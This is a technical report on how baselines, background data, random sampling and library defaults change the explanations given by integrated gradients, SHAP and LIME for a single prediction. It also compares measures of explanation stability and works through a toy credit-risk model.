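# How baselines, sampling and settings change an attribution method's explanation of one prediction

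## How three attribution methods explain one prediction

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It takes the model and one input, such as a loan applicant's record, and returns an attribution, which is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that divides the prediction among the features. Lenders and hospitals use attributions to justify automated decisions to the people affected, and reviewers use them to check the model. Three of the best-known methods are integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME. Each has settings that the user must choose or leave at their defaults, and SHAP and LIME usually also draw random samples. The same method can therefore give different explanations of the same prediction, even if the model hasn't changed.

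In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a neural network on German Credit, a public dataset of about a thousand loan applicants with sixteen features each. The network denies a loan, with high confidence, to an applicant they call Alice. In one run of SHAP, the three top-ranked features are her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run, with the same network and the same record, they are her savings, checking account status and credit history. The prediction is the same, but the two lists have no feature in common. If Alice used the first list to decide what to change before applying again, she might ask for a smaller or shorter loan, whereas the second list might lead her to increase her savings.

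Alice's case is extreme. For the same type of network on German Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that the feature that ranked first for an applicant on average over five runs also ranked first in about 96–97% of the individual runs. On a larger credit dataset, the figure was about 70%.

### Attribution and completeness

We denote the model by $f$, the input with its $d$ features by $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and the features' scores by $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$. A score is meaningful only relative to a reference. For example, "her savings lowered the prediction by 0.1" is incomplete without saying what the prediction was lowered from. One common reference is a baseline, a single input $x'$ with which the method compares $x$. Another is the average prediction over a set of other people.

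Many methods satisfy a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the reference prediction:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model that sets insurance premiums. Because the output is an amount of money, a customer can reasonably expect the parts of the explanation to sum to the difference they are meant to explain. But completeness constrains only that total, not how much of it goes to each feature, and it holds for any baseline.

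### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients for neural networks. The gradient at the input, which is the slope of the prediction with respect to each feature, is a natural starting point for such a method, but it can be zero where a feature has already had its full effect. Their example is a model with one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a score that uses only this gradient is also zero, even though the feature has raised the prediction by 1.

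Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the features move in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The method averages the slope of $f$ with respect to feature $i$ along this line, then multiplies the average by the feature's total change. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the results for all features add up to the total change in $f$, so the method satisfies completeness.

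A computer cannot evaluate the gradient at infinitely many points, so the software evaluates it at a finite number of steps and takes a weighted average. Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. The method needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out decision trees, because their output changes only in jumps and has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

### Shapley values and SHAP

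SHAP borrows its scores from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players according to what each player adds to the groups he or she might join. In SHAP the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features that keep the applicant's own values while the method treats the others as absent. A value function $v(S)$ specifies what the model predicts when only that coalition is present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

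$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The bracket on the right is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, which is how much the value changes when $i$ joins the coalition $S$. The fraction weights this contribution by the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ when the features arrive one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival.

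Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP usually fills the gap with values from background data, a set of rows for other people. Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with an applicant who has a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. To find what payment history adds to the coalition of savings and loan size, SHAP keeps those two values, takes the payment history from each background row in turn and averages the predictions. It then subtracts this average from the prediction with the applicant's own payment history. It does the same for the other three coalitions that payment history can join: savings alone, loan size alone and the empty coalition. The score for payment history is a weighted average of the four differences, with weights of 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. The scores of the three features add up to the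 applicant's prediction minus the average prediction over the background data, which is completeness with an average as the reference.

This procedure uses a marginal value function, because it draws values for the absent features independently of the present ones. A conditional value function draws them conditional on the values of the present features, and generally gives different scores when features depend on each other.

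The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature. German Credit's sixteen features give 65,536 coalitions, so practical versions of SHAP take a sample. According to the SHAP library's documentation, Kernel SHAP works for any model and estimates the scores with a specially weighted linear regression on coalitions. Permutation SHAP, also in the library, goes through the features in a random order, forwards and then backwards. One such double pass gives exact scores if the model has no interactions among three or more features. Tree SHAP is for tree models. With background data, it uses the "interventional" approach, another name for the marginal value function. Without background data, it uses the number of training examples that reached each leaf, according to the documentation.

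Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even when both are exact and use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the model $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, where the prediction rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. Along this line $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so only $x_1$ affects the prediction and it receives the full attribution of 1. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be raised. If $x_1$ is raised first, the minimum stays at 0 until $x_2$ is raised too, so $x_2$ receives the full 1. In the opposite order $x_1$ receives it, so the average is one half for each input. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either one is somewhat subjective.

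### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple surrogate model, normally a linear one, to the original model's behaviour around the input being explained, and reports the surrogate's coefficients as scores. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the four steps of the version for tables of numerical data.

1. LIME divides the range of every feature into bins, by default four, with a quarter of the training data in each. This step is discretization.
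2. It creates artificial applicants. For each feature it picks a bin at random, with equal chances, and then draws a number inside that bin from a bell curve that it cuts off at the edges. It draws each feature separately, so correlations between features in the training data leave no trace in the sample.
3. It obtains the model's prediction for each artificial applicant and gives that applicant a weight, which is 1 if all features fall in the same bins as those of the real applicant and shrinks with every feature that does not.
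4. It fits a linear model to the weighted predictions. The inputs to this model are not the original numbers but a row of ones and zeros, where $z_j = 1$ means that feature $j$ lies in the real applicant's bin.

The weight of an artificial applicant with $k$ features outside the real applicant's bins is

$$\pi = \exp\left(\frac{-k}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width, the setting that decides how quickly a sample loses weight as it departs from the explained input. A small width concentrates the fit on close neighbours, and a large one lets every sample count almost equally.

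A LIME score thus refers to a range of values. It is the amount by which the surrogate's prediction changes when, for example, the number of missed payments lies in the applicant's bin instead of any other bin. LIME scores do not generally satisfy completeness. At the explained input, all the $z_j$ equal 1, so the intercept and the scores add up to the surrogate's prediction, which can differ from the original model's. To help users judge this gap, the LIME library computes the surrogate's prediction and a measure of fit (the share of variance that the surrogate accounts for).

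### Target and estimation error

Two explanations of one prediction can differ because their settings define different quantities or because a run computed its quantity inexactly. In this report, a method's target is the exact scores it would return under given settings with unlimited computation. The estimation error is the gap between an actual run's scores and the target.

For integrated gradients the target is the integral, and for SHAP it is the full sum over coalitions. LIME also has a target, though this is less obvious because every run fits a new line to new random samples. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that as the number of samples grows, the coefficients settle around one fixed vector, for which they give an explicit formula. The proof assumes that the model's output is bounded, that the explained input lies within the range of the bins, and that the regression has no penalty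 on large coefficients. LIME applies such a penalty by default, but they found that it made virtually no difference with 5,000 samples and an ordinary kernel width. Their formula contains the model, the bins, the bell curves inside the bins and the kernel width, but not the number of samples or the random seed.

The same division applies to the other two methods. The baseline, the background data and the value function change the target, while integration steps, sampled coalitions and seeds change only the estimation error. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort attribution methods by five choices: the value function, the reference, the path of integration, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the rule some methods use to pass credit back through a network's layers. All five determine the target, and Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method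 needs assumptions of this kind.

Using more model evaluations, samples or steps reduces estimation error, but it doesn't resolve a disagreement between explanations that use different baselines, because each may already be the exact answer to a different question. Agreement between reruns doesn't necessarily mean that estimation error is small. If the user fixes the random seed, SHAP or LIME can return identical scores every time without any reduction in error. Basic integrated gradients uses no random numbers, so a run with too few steps repeats the same error every time.

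Some settings can both define the value function and make the resulting scores an estimate. Background data is the most important case. A chosen set of 100 rows defines a value function with its own exact Shapley values. But if those rows are a random sample from a training set of thousands, their scores also estimate the scores that the whole training set would give. The SHAP library can take such a sample without the user asking for one. Its standard component for filling in absent features in tables keeps at most 100 background rows by default and draws a subsample when the user supplies more. A user who passes in 10,000 rows may believe that they have defined the reference population, when the library is using only a sample of it.

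Alice's two explanations involve this ambiguity. Hwang and colleagues drew 100 new background rows for every run and let Kernel SHAP evaluate at most 1,024 coalitions. All the resulting disagreement is estimation error if the runs are judged against the full training data, but if each run is judged against its own 100 rows, part of the disagreement is a change of target and only the part from unevaluated coalitions is error. The first reading seems better for a lender, who presumably wants to compare Alice with applicants in general rather than with the 100 drawn for a particular run.

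Feature selection is another mixed case. By default, Kernel SHAP and LIME each keep ten features, so at least six columns of a sixteen-column table get no score of their own, however many samples the user draws. This limit is therefore part of the target, but which ten features are kept can depend on the random draw. LIME's kernel width also changes the target, and a very small width increases the estimation error as well, because few samples then have enough weight to stabilize the fit.

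### Default settings in three libraries

Most users encounter these settings as defaults. The table lists the main defaults in the documentation of the Python libraries shap, lime and Captum. Captum is a library for explaining neural networks, and the reference page used for it is *Integrated Gradients*.

| Method and library | Setting | Default | What a change affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, Captum | Baseline | Zero for every feature | Target |
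| | Multiplication by input minus baseline | On | Target |
| | Integration steps | 50 | Estimation error |
| | Integration rule | Gauss–Legendre | Estimation error |
| Kernel SHAP, SHAP | Background data | None: the user must supply it | Target; also error if the rows are a random sample |
| | Output scale | The model's own | Target |
| | Samples per prediction | 2 × features + 2,048 | Estimation error |
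| | Features kept | 10 | Both |
| Masking for tables, SHAP | Background rows used | At most 100 | Both |
| Permutation SHAP, SHAP | Random seed | None | Estimation error |
| Tree SHAP, SHAP | Treatment of absent features | Marginal if the user supplies background data, otherwise training counts in the trees | Target |
| Tabular LIME, LIME | Bins | Quartiles | Target |
| | Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | Target; also error when very small |
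| | Surrogate model | Ridge regression (linear, with a penalty on large coefficients) | Target |
| | Samples | 5,000 | Estimation error |
| | Features kept | 10 | Both |
| | Random seed | None | Estimation error |

The libraries differ in how much they leave to the user. Kernel SHAP requires the user to supply background data. Captum uses a baseline of zero if the user doesn't specify one, which can be a sensible reference or an impossible value, depending on the feature. If the user requests it, Captum also reports how far the scores are from satisfying completeness, which is a useful check on the number of steps.

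Published descriptions do not always match the software. For example, Garreau and von Luxburg give LIME's default kernel width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, but the library's documentation gives $0.75\sqrt{d}$. An artificial applicant who shares none of the real applicant's bins gets a weight of about 0.51 under the paper's formula and 0.41 under the documentation's, regardless of the number of features.

Defaults also change over time. Before version 0.47.0 of shap, Kernel SHAP selected features by a statistical criterion when it had evaluated less than a fifth of the possible coalitions, and otherwise kept all features. Since 0.47.0, it has kept ten features by default. Two analysts who report "Kernel SHAP with default settings" may have computed different targets if only one of them used a version older than 0.47.0.

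### A toy model of credit risk

A small invented model makes it possible to follow the effect of each setting by hand. It predicts an applicant's risk by multiplying two numbers:

$$\text{risk} = \text{missed payments} \times \text{open credit lines}$$

The applicant has missed 2 payments and has 6 open credit lines, so the input is $(2, 6)$ and the risk is 12.

The product matters because neither feature adds any risk without the other. Setting either the missed payments or the credit lines alone to zero lowers the risk by 12. The two drops total 24, twice the amount there is to explain, so a method that satisfies completeness needs a rule for dividing the joint effect between the features. If the model added the two numbers instead of multiplying them, each feature would have a separate effect and there would be no joint effect to divide.

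The model is also small enough for exact calculation. Let the baseline be an applicant with $m'$ missed payments and $c'$ credit lines. The values of the four coalitions are $m'c'$ with neither feature present, $2c'$ with only the missed payments present, $6m'$ with only the credit lines present, and 12 with both. The slope with respect to missed payments is the number of credit lines, and the slope with respect to credit lines is the number of missed payments. Both slopes change at a constant rate along a straight line, so the integral needs no numerical approximation.

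For this applicant, integrated gradients and SHAP have no estimation error once the baseline or background data is fixed, so two of their explanations differ only if their targets differ. Besides the formula and the applicant's two numbers, LIME needs a table of other applicants, which it uses to set its bins. Its target for the same risk of 12 therefore depends on who else is in that table.

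## Measuring how far two explanations of one prediction differ

To tell how much a baseline, a background dataset or a random seed affects an explanation, we need to measure the distance between two explanations. Researchers do this in many ways and often call the result the method's "stability". That word has at least three meanings, and a method can be stable in one sense but not in another.

### Three meanings of stability

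Run-to-run stability is how closely explanations from repeated runs agree when the model, input and settings are the same. Setting sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when the user changes a setting, such as the baseline, but keeps the model and input the same. Input robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the mathematical definitions of such properties and found that what one paper calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity. The review uses "robustness" and "sensitivity" for how much an explanation changes when the input changes. A paper can therefore report that a method is stable without running it twice on the same input.

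Only run-to-run stability and setting sensitivity concern the explanation of one fixed input. When the input changes, the prediction usually changes too, and the explanation should change with it. In the toy model of credit risk, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each feature 6 of the applicant's risk of 12. If the applicant misses a third payment, the risk rises to 18 and each score rises to 9. A test of input robustness would count this as a change in the explanation, but the scores would have violated completeness if they had stayed at 6.

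Changing the input can also expose a weakness of the model instead of the attribution method. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, added random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel to an image, and their network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%, although the copies still resembled the original. *Rethinking Robustness* proposes comparing explanations only between inputs that give nearly the same network output. This makes the test of input robustness fairer, but it doesn't measure how far two explanations of the original image can differ.

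Earlier work separated changes in settings from changes in input, but it put all settings into one group. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) counts both LIME's number of samples and the baseline of integrated gradients as hyperparameters, and *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) includes the random seed. The baseline belongs in a separate group because it changes the target.

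### The main measures

Sarpong and Commey advise checking that two explanations concern the same model output and the same features before comparing them. This check matters most when the methods differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 said that the numerical scores of different methods are not directly comparable. Scores from two runs of one method on the same output scale share a unit, so they can be subtracted.

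Let $\phi$ and $\phi'$ be two explanations of the same prediction, each with $d$ scores. The Euclidean distance is

$$D(\phi, \phi') = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} (\phi_i - \phi'_i)^2}$$

This measure is in the units of the model's output and ignores the order of the features. The data scientists interviewed cared more about the order and the signs. Twenty-one of the 25 regarded a different set of top features as a disagreement, 19 a different sign, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order between particular features of interest, such as salary and credit score. They were talking about different methods, but someone given two runs of the same method would notice the same things.

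Let $T_k(\phi)$ be the set of the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores. Krishna and colleagues define sign agreement as the share of the top $k$ that both explanations contain with the same sign:

$$\mathrm{SA}_k = \frac{\big|\{i \in T_k(\phi) \cap T_k(\phi') : \mathrm{sign}(\phi_i) = \mathrm{sign}(\phi'_i)\}\big|}{k}$$

The top-$k$ Jaccard distance ignores signs and order, and measures only how far the two sets differ:

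$$J_k = 1 - \frac{|T_k(\phi) \cap T_k(\phi')|}{|T_k(\phi) \cup T_k(\phi')|}$$

For $k = 3$ it can take only four values: 0 if the sets are the same, 0.5 if one feature is replaced, 0.8 if two are, and 1 if the sets have nothing in common.

Rank correlation uses the whole ranking. If $r_i$ and $r'_i$ are the positions of feature $i$ in the two rankings by absolute score, and there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient is

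$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_{i} (r_i - r'_i)^2}{d(d^2 - 1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two explanations rank the features identically and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Its drawback is that it treats all positions alike. With twelve features, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.993, whether they are the top two or the bottom two.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top. At each depth $\ell$ it takes $A_\ell$, the share of features that the two top-$\ell$ lists have in common, and forms a weighted average. In the version that Hwang and colleagues use,

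$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p) \sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1} A_\ell + p^d A_d, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{1}{d}$$

The factor $p$ sets how quickly the weight falls with depth. Identical rankings give 1, so $1 - \mathrm{RBO}$ serves as a distance.

The simplest measure is whether the leading feature changes between reruns, and there are two ways to count this. The any-run count is the share of inputs for which at least two reruns have different leading features. The pairwise count is the share of all pairs of reruns whose leading features differ. Suppose that three of five runs rank savings first for an applicant and two rank loan size first. The any-run count records one change for this applicant, while the pairwise count records differences in 6 of 10 pairs. On a large credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues obtained 67.7% with the any-run count and 42.9% with the pairwise count from the same runs. The any-run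 count can rise but never fall as the user adds runs, so it means little without the number of runs.

Comparing rankings also requires a rule for ties. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi, 2024) shows that RBO can differ substantially depending on whether it accounts for ties or breaks them arbitrarily. Attributions have many ties when the software keeps only ten features, because all the others score exactly zero. Hwang and colleagues used a medical dataset with 278 features, so 268 were tied in every explanation. Any order among those 268 comes from the sorting routine, not the model.

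### The same distance with and without a change of ranking

Suppose one run gives four features the scores (0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07) and another gives them (0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10). The differences are 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, so the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{0.0020} \approx 0.045$. The top feature in the first run comes last in the second, and the two runs' top three differ by one feature, even though the distance looks small.

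The same four differences can also leave the ranking unchanged. For example, if the scores go from (0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.02) to (0.37, 0.19, 0.11, 0.05), the distance is again 0.045.

| Measure | Nearly equal scores | Widely spaced scores |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Sign agreement, top three | 0.67 | 1 |
| Jaccard distance, top three | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | −1 | 1 |
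| 1 − RBO | 0.48 | 0 |
| Leading feature | Changes | Stays the same |

Sign agreement is only 0.67 for the nearly equal scores, although no sign has changed, because it counts a replaced feature as a disagreement. The other rank measures (Jaccard distance, rank correlation and RBO) ignore signs. They would all indicate perfect agreement if a leading score went from 0.10 to −0.10, because its absolute value would stay the same.

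It is debatable whether reversing the order of four nearly equal scores is a serious disagreement. Kiourti and colleagues repeat a criticism from earlier work that ranking measures penalize changes in attributions unfairly. Someone who sees all four scores would probably conclude from either run that the features matter about equally. But the reversal matters to the extent that people receive the ranking instead of the scores. For example, if a lender tells the applicant only the main reason, the two runs produce different letters.

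In other cases, the scores change but the ranking of features stays nearly the same. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin before passing it to the unchanged model. With three bins of equal width, Kernel SHAP's score for age changed by a median of 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability. The typical person's top three features stayed the same, and the median rank correlation was 0.979, so reporting only the correlation would have hidden the change in age's score.

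### What to compare a distance with

A raw value is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which values are possible. With four features, a top-three Jaccard distance of 0.5 is the largest possible value, because any two sets of three must share at least two features. With sixteen features, 0.5 is the smallest possible value above zero. The 0.48 for $1 - \mathrm{RBO}$ in the table is also the maximum for four features, even though the scale appears to run to 1.

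One way to judge the size of a setting's effect is to compare it with the variation between reruns. Patel reran both explainers on the original ages with different seeds. Kernel SHAP's score for age moved by a median of only 0.00036 between reruns, so the effect of the three equal-width bins was 59 times as large. For LIME, binning had a larger effect than rerunning in only two of six conditions. Binning also changes the model's input, so this experiment does not isolate an explainer setting, but the same comparison works for a baseline or a kernel width.

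Patel used the same seed before and after binning, so an effect can be real even if its ratio to rerun noise is below 1. Taking more samples reduces the noise, which raises the ratio even if the effect stays the same. The ratio of 59 therefore shows that the change is detectable, but its size is two percentage points. Basic integrated gradients has no rerun noise, so this ratio cannot be calculated for it.

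Rerun noise cannot serve as its own yardstick, so Hwang and colleagues compare it with two models of random explanations. For Euclidean distances they use a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total at random among the features. They set the total to $T = 0.4$ and give the top third of the features (a group of size $r$, rounded down) an expected share $s$ of it. A concentration $\kappa$ determines how closely each random division keeps to the expected shares. The expected squared distance between two independent divisions is

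$$\mathbb{E}\,D^2 = \frac{2T^2}{\kappa + 1}\left(1 - \frac{s^2}{r} - \frac{(1-s)^2}{d-r}\right)$$

and its square root is the reference. Hwang and colleagues vary $s$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\kappa$ from 5 to 15, which gives a range of references, and count a distance as notable if it exceeds the lower end. For four features the range is about 0.08 to 0.18. The distance of 0.045 in the example is well below it, so by this yardstick the complete reversal is nothing remarkable.

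For rankings they use a Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking $\pi_0$ and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs of features they put in the opposite order:

$$P(\pi) \propto q^{\,\text{number of pairs ordered differently in } \pi \text{ and } \pi_0}$$

With $q = 0.4$, each additional inverted pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.4. Hwang and colleagues draw two rankings around the same centre, compute the distance between them, and average it over 20,000 such draws for $q = 0.3$, 0.4 and 0.5. For the top three of four features, there are few enough cases to calculate the average Jaccard distance exactly, and it lies between 0.23 and 0.31. The reversed example's distance of 0.5 is above this range, although the same two explanations fall below the reference for magnitudes.

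Both references depend heavily on the chosen parameters. In the four-feature case, the upper end of the Dirichlet range is about twice the lower end. Hwang and colleagues picked the central values because they roughly matched the attributions and variability they observed, so a distance above a reference is closer to "more than is typical here" than to "more than chance would produce". The fixed total also makes some disagreements impossible to detect. If an applicant's absolute scores add up to only 0.05 in each run, the two explanations can be at most 0.1 apart, even if they share no features. With sixteen features, that is below even the lower end of the range, which is about 0.13.

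Exceeding a reference is also not a significance test, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. Their procedure compares individual distances with the average for random pairs, which individual random pairs often exceed. For four features and $q = 0.3$, about 45% of pairs drawn from the Mallows model would exceed the threshold for the top-three Jaccard distance, whereas a conventional test would keep this rate at about 5%. In their experiments with the top three, the threshold is always below 0.5 (0.298 for German Credit), which is the smallest possible distance between two different top-three sets, so any pair whose sets differ exceeds it. The share of reruns with a changed top three gives the same information and requires no random model.

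The Mallows model seems more useful for judging a whole group of reruns. Hwang and colleagues take the average number of inverted pairs across an applicant's five runs and calculate how often five random rankings would disagree at least that much. The result is 0.2% for Alice and 68% for the median German Credit applicant. This shows how unusual Alice is, although the percentages depend on $q$.

### Matching the measure to the use

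If a lender reports a list of main reasons, the top-$k$ Jaccard distance is the natural choice, with $k$ equal to the number of reasons listed. Sign agreement is worth adding if the list shows whether each feature helped or hurt. If the order also matters, the share of reruns with a different top feature is easier to explain to an outsider than RBO, but RBO is better for comparing many long lists.

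Heatmaps, which colour an image by the scores of its pixels, need other measures. Krishna and colleagues argue that "the top $k$ features" means little when each feature is a single pixel, and apply the top-$k$ measures only to larger patches of the image. Bansal and colleagues compare whole heatmaps using rank correlation, the structural similarity index (which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast) and a measure of whether edges run in the same directions. They also found heatmaps that looked stable even though the individual pixel scores varied considerably. A measure of visual similarity is enough if people only look at the map, but not if a later calculation uses the pixel scores.

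For a numerical contribution, such as "your savings lowered the score by 0.05", the change in that one score matters more than any summary over all features. Hwang and colleagues calculate it as the average absolute difference between runs:

$$S_i = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{r < s} \big|\phi_i^{(r)} - \phi_i^{(s)}\big|$$

where $R$ is the number of runs. The result is in the units of the model's output, so a reader can compare it directly with the reported 0.05. This is not true of all magnitude measures. For example, cosine distance, one of many that *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists in its review of evaluation methods, compares only the proportions between scores and would be zero if every score doubled.

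None of these measures shows whether an explanation is correct. A program that gave every applicant the same scores for income, savings and age would be perfectly stable across reruns, settings and inputs, even though it never used the model. Only a check against the model's behaviour, such as a faithfulness test, would show that its explanations are useless.

Real methods can have a milder form of the same problem. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background rows in Kernel SHAP with K-Means cluster centres, which made reruns much more consistent. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, however, the top three features differed from those found using the full training data as background in 89% of cases with cluster centres, compared with 6% with random rows. Reruns with cluster centres give similar scores, but for a different value function from the one the full training data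 defines.

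## The baseline in integrated gradients

The baseline is part of the quantity that integrated gradients is meant to compute, so changing the baseline can change the explanation even when the software computes the integral exactly. A new baseline can change how the features rank, and it can make a feature that counted against an applicant count in the applicant's favour.

### Three baselines for one applicant

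In the toy model of credit risk, an applicant with 2 missed payments and 6 open credit lines has a risk of 2 × 6 = 12. For an input $(x_1, x_2)$ and a baseline $(a, b)$, the exact scores for missed payments and credit lines are

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (x_1 - a)\,\frac{b + x_2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (x_2 - b)\,\frac{a + x_1}{2}$$

The fraction is the average slope along the straight line. For missed payments, the slope equals the number of credit lines, so this average is halfway between $b$ and $x_2$.

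| Baseline (missed payments, credit lines) | Risk at the baseline | Difference to explain | Score for missed payments | Score for credit lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 5) | 5 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| (3, 2) | 6 | 6 | −4 | 10 |

Compared with someone who has no missed payments and no credit lines, both features contribute equally to the applicant's risk. Compared with someone who has 1 missed payment and 5 credit lines, missed payments contribute more, because one more missed payment adds five or six to the risk and one more credit line adds only one or two. Compared with someone who has 3 missed payments and 2 credit lines, the applicant's missed payments lower the risk by 4, because the applicant has only 2, and the credit lines raise it by 10. A lender looking for the main reason would find a tie in the first row, missed payments in the second and credit lines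 in the third.

The score for missed payments also depends on $b$, the baseline number of credit lines. With $a = 0$, raising $b$ from 0 to 6 doubles the score from 6 to 12. If the model added the two feature values, the score would be $2 - a$ for any $b$. In a model with interactions, a poorly chosen baseline value for one feature can therefore distort the scores of others.

### The blind spot

A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. With the baseline (2, 3), the applicant's missed payments score 0 and the credit lines score 6. These scores reasonably explain why the applicant is riskier than someone with the same missed payments and half as many credit lines. But missed payments still matter, since the risk would fall from 12 to 0 without them.

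The same thing happens to dark objects in images. Black pixels have the value zero, so with a black baseline a dark pixel gets a score near zero no matter how strongly the network responds to it. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied integrated gradients to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that heatmaps with a black baseline mostly failed to highlight dark objects. If a network recognized a black cat by its fur, such a heatmap might show mainly the sofa behind it. A white baseline would have the same problem with white objects.

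Captum lets the user switch off the multiplication by $x_i - x'_i$, which leaves only the average slopes. For the baseline (2, 3), these are 4.5 for missed payments and 2 for credit lines, so the blind spot disappears. However, the scores no longer satisfy completeness, and one is in risk per missed payment while the other is in risk per credit line.

### The original advice

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero prediction and no signal.

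If the prediction at the baseline is near zero, the scores add up to approximately the prediction, and the user can read them without thinking about the reference. But this condition determines only the total. In the toy model, anyone with no missed payments or no credit lines has a risk of zero, so (0, 0), (0, 6) and (2, 0) all meet the condition. With (0, 0), each feature scores 6. With (0, 6), missed payments get all 12, and with (2, 0), credit lines do.

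Sundararajan and colleagues also require the baseline to contain no signal, because an unsuitable image can still produce a near-zero prediction. For example, someone could make a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope so that a network's score for "elephant" is zero. An explanation of an elephant photograph relative to that baseline could then contain traces of the altered microscope. They suggest using a black image or random noise instead, and say that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

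This advice suits a network that detects objects, where an output of zero means that the object is absent. It is harder to follow when the model predicts a quantity, because zero may not be neutral, as with a forecast of 0°C. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that the "null" state of the atmosphere or a similar system is ambiguous. They list alternatives including the average climate for the date, a reference forecast and another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions). If the baseline is the average climate, the scores explain why the model predicts a warmer day than usual for the time of year.

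It is also hard to choose a baseline that represents "no signal" in tabular data. An income of zero is the smallest possible value, but a lender would almost certainly treat it as information about the applicant.

### Zero depends on how the data are stored

Captum's default baseline is zero, but what zero represents depends on how the data was prepared. Suppose an engineer subtracts 3 from every applicant's missed payments and 2 from every applicant's credit lines, and the model adds the numbers back before multiplying, so its predictions don't change. The applicant's record is now (−1, 4), and a baseline of (0, 0) represents 3 missed payments and 2 credit lines. With the default baseline, the scores are now −4 and 10, compared with 6 and 6 for the original data.

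Kindermans and colleagues studied how constant shifts like this affect attribution methods. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their work as showing that the zero baseline is unreliable and that the baseline has to fit the task and field. The problem can easily happen by accident, because image software often subtracts an average colour before passing a picture to a network. A baseline of zeros is then a uniform grey image instead of a black one.

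Higgs and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for a related method that always uses zero as its reference. They work with Lorenz-63, a simple chaotic system with three variables. The system never visits the all-zero state in the original coordinates, but after the usual standardization, zero represents the average state.

Even if zero has the intended meaning, the inputs along the path from it may be unrealistic. Sarpong and Commey note that the early part of a straight line from a zero baseline can lie outside the range of the training data. The network extrapolates there, and its training does not constrain the gradients that the method integrates.

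### Alternatives to a zero baseline

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) is an early detailed discussion of alternative baselines, using image classifiers as a case study. It connects each baseline to an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. According to Morasso and colleagues, it compares zero, noise, blurred and maximum-distance baselines and finds none optimal.

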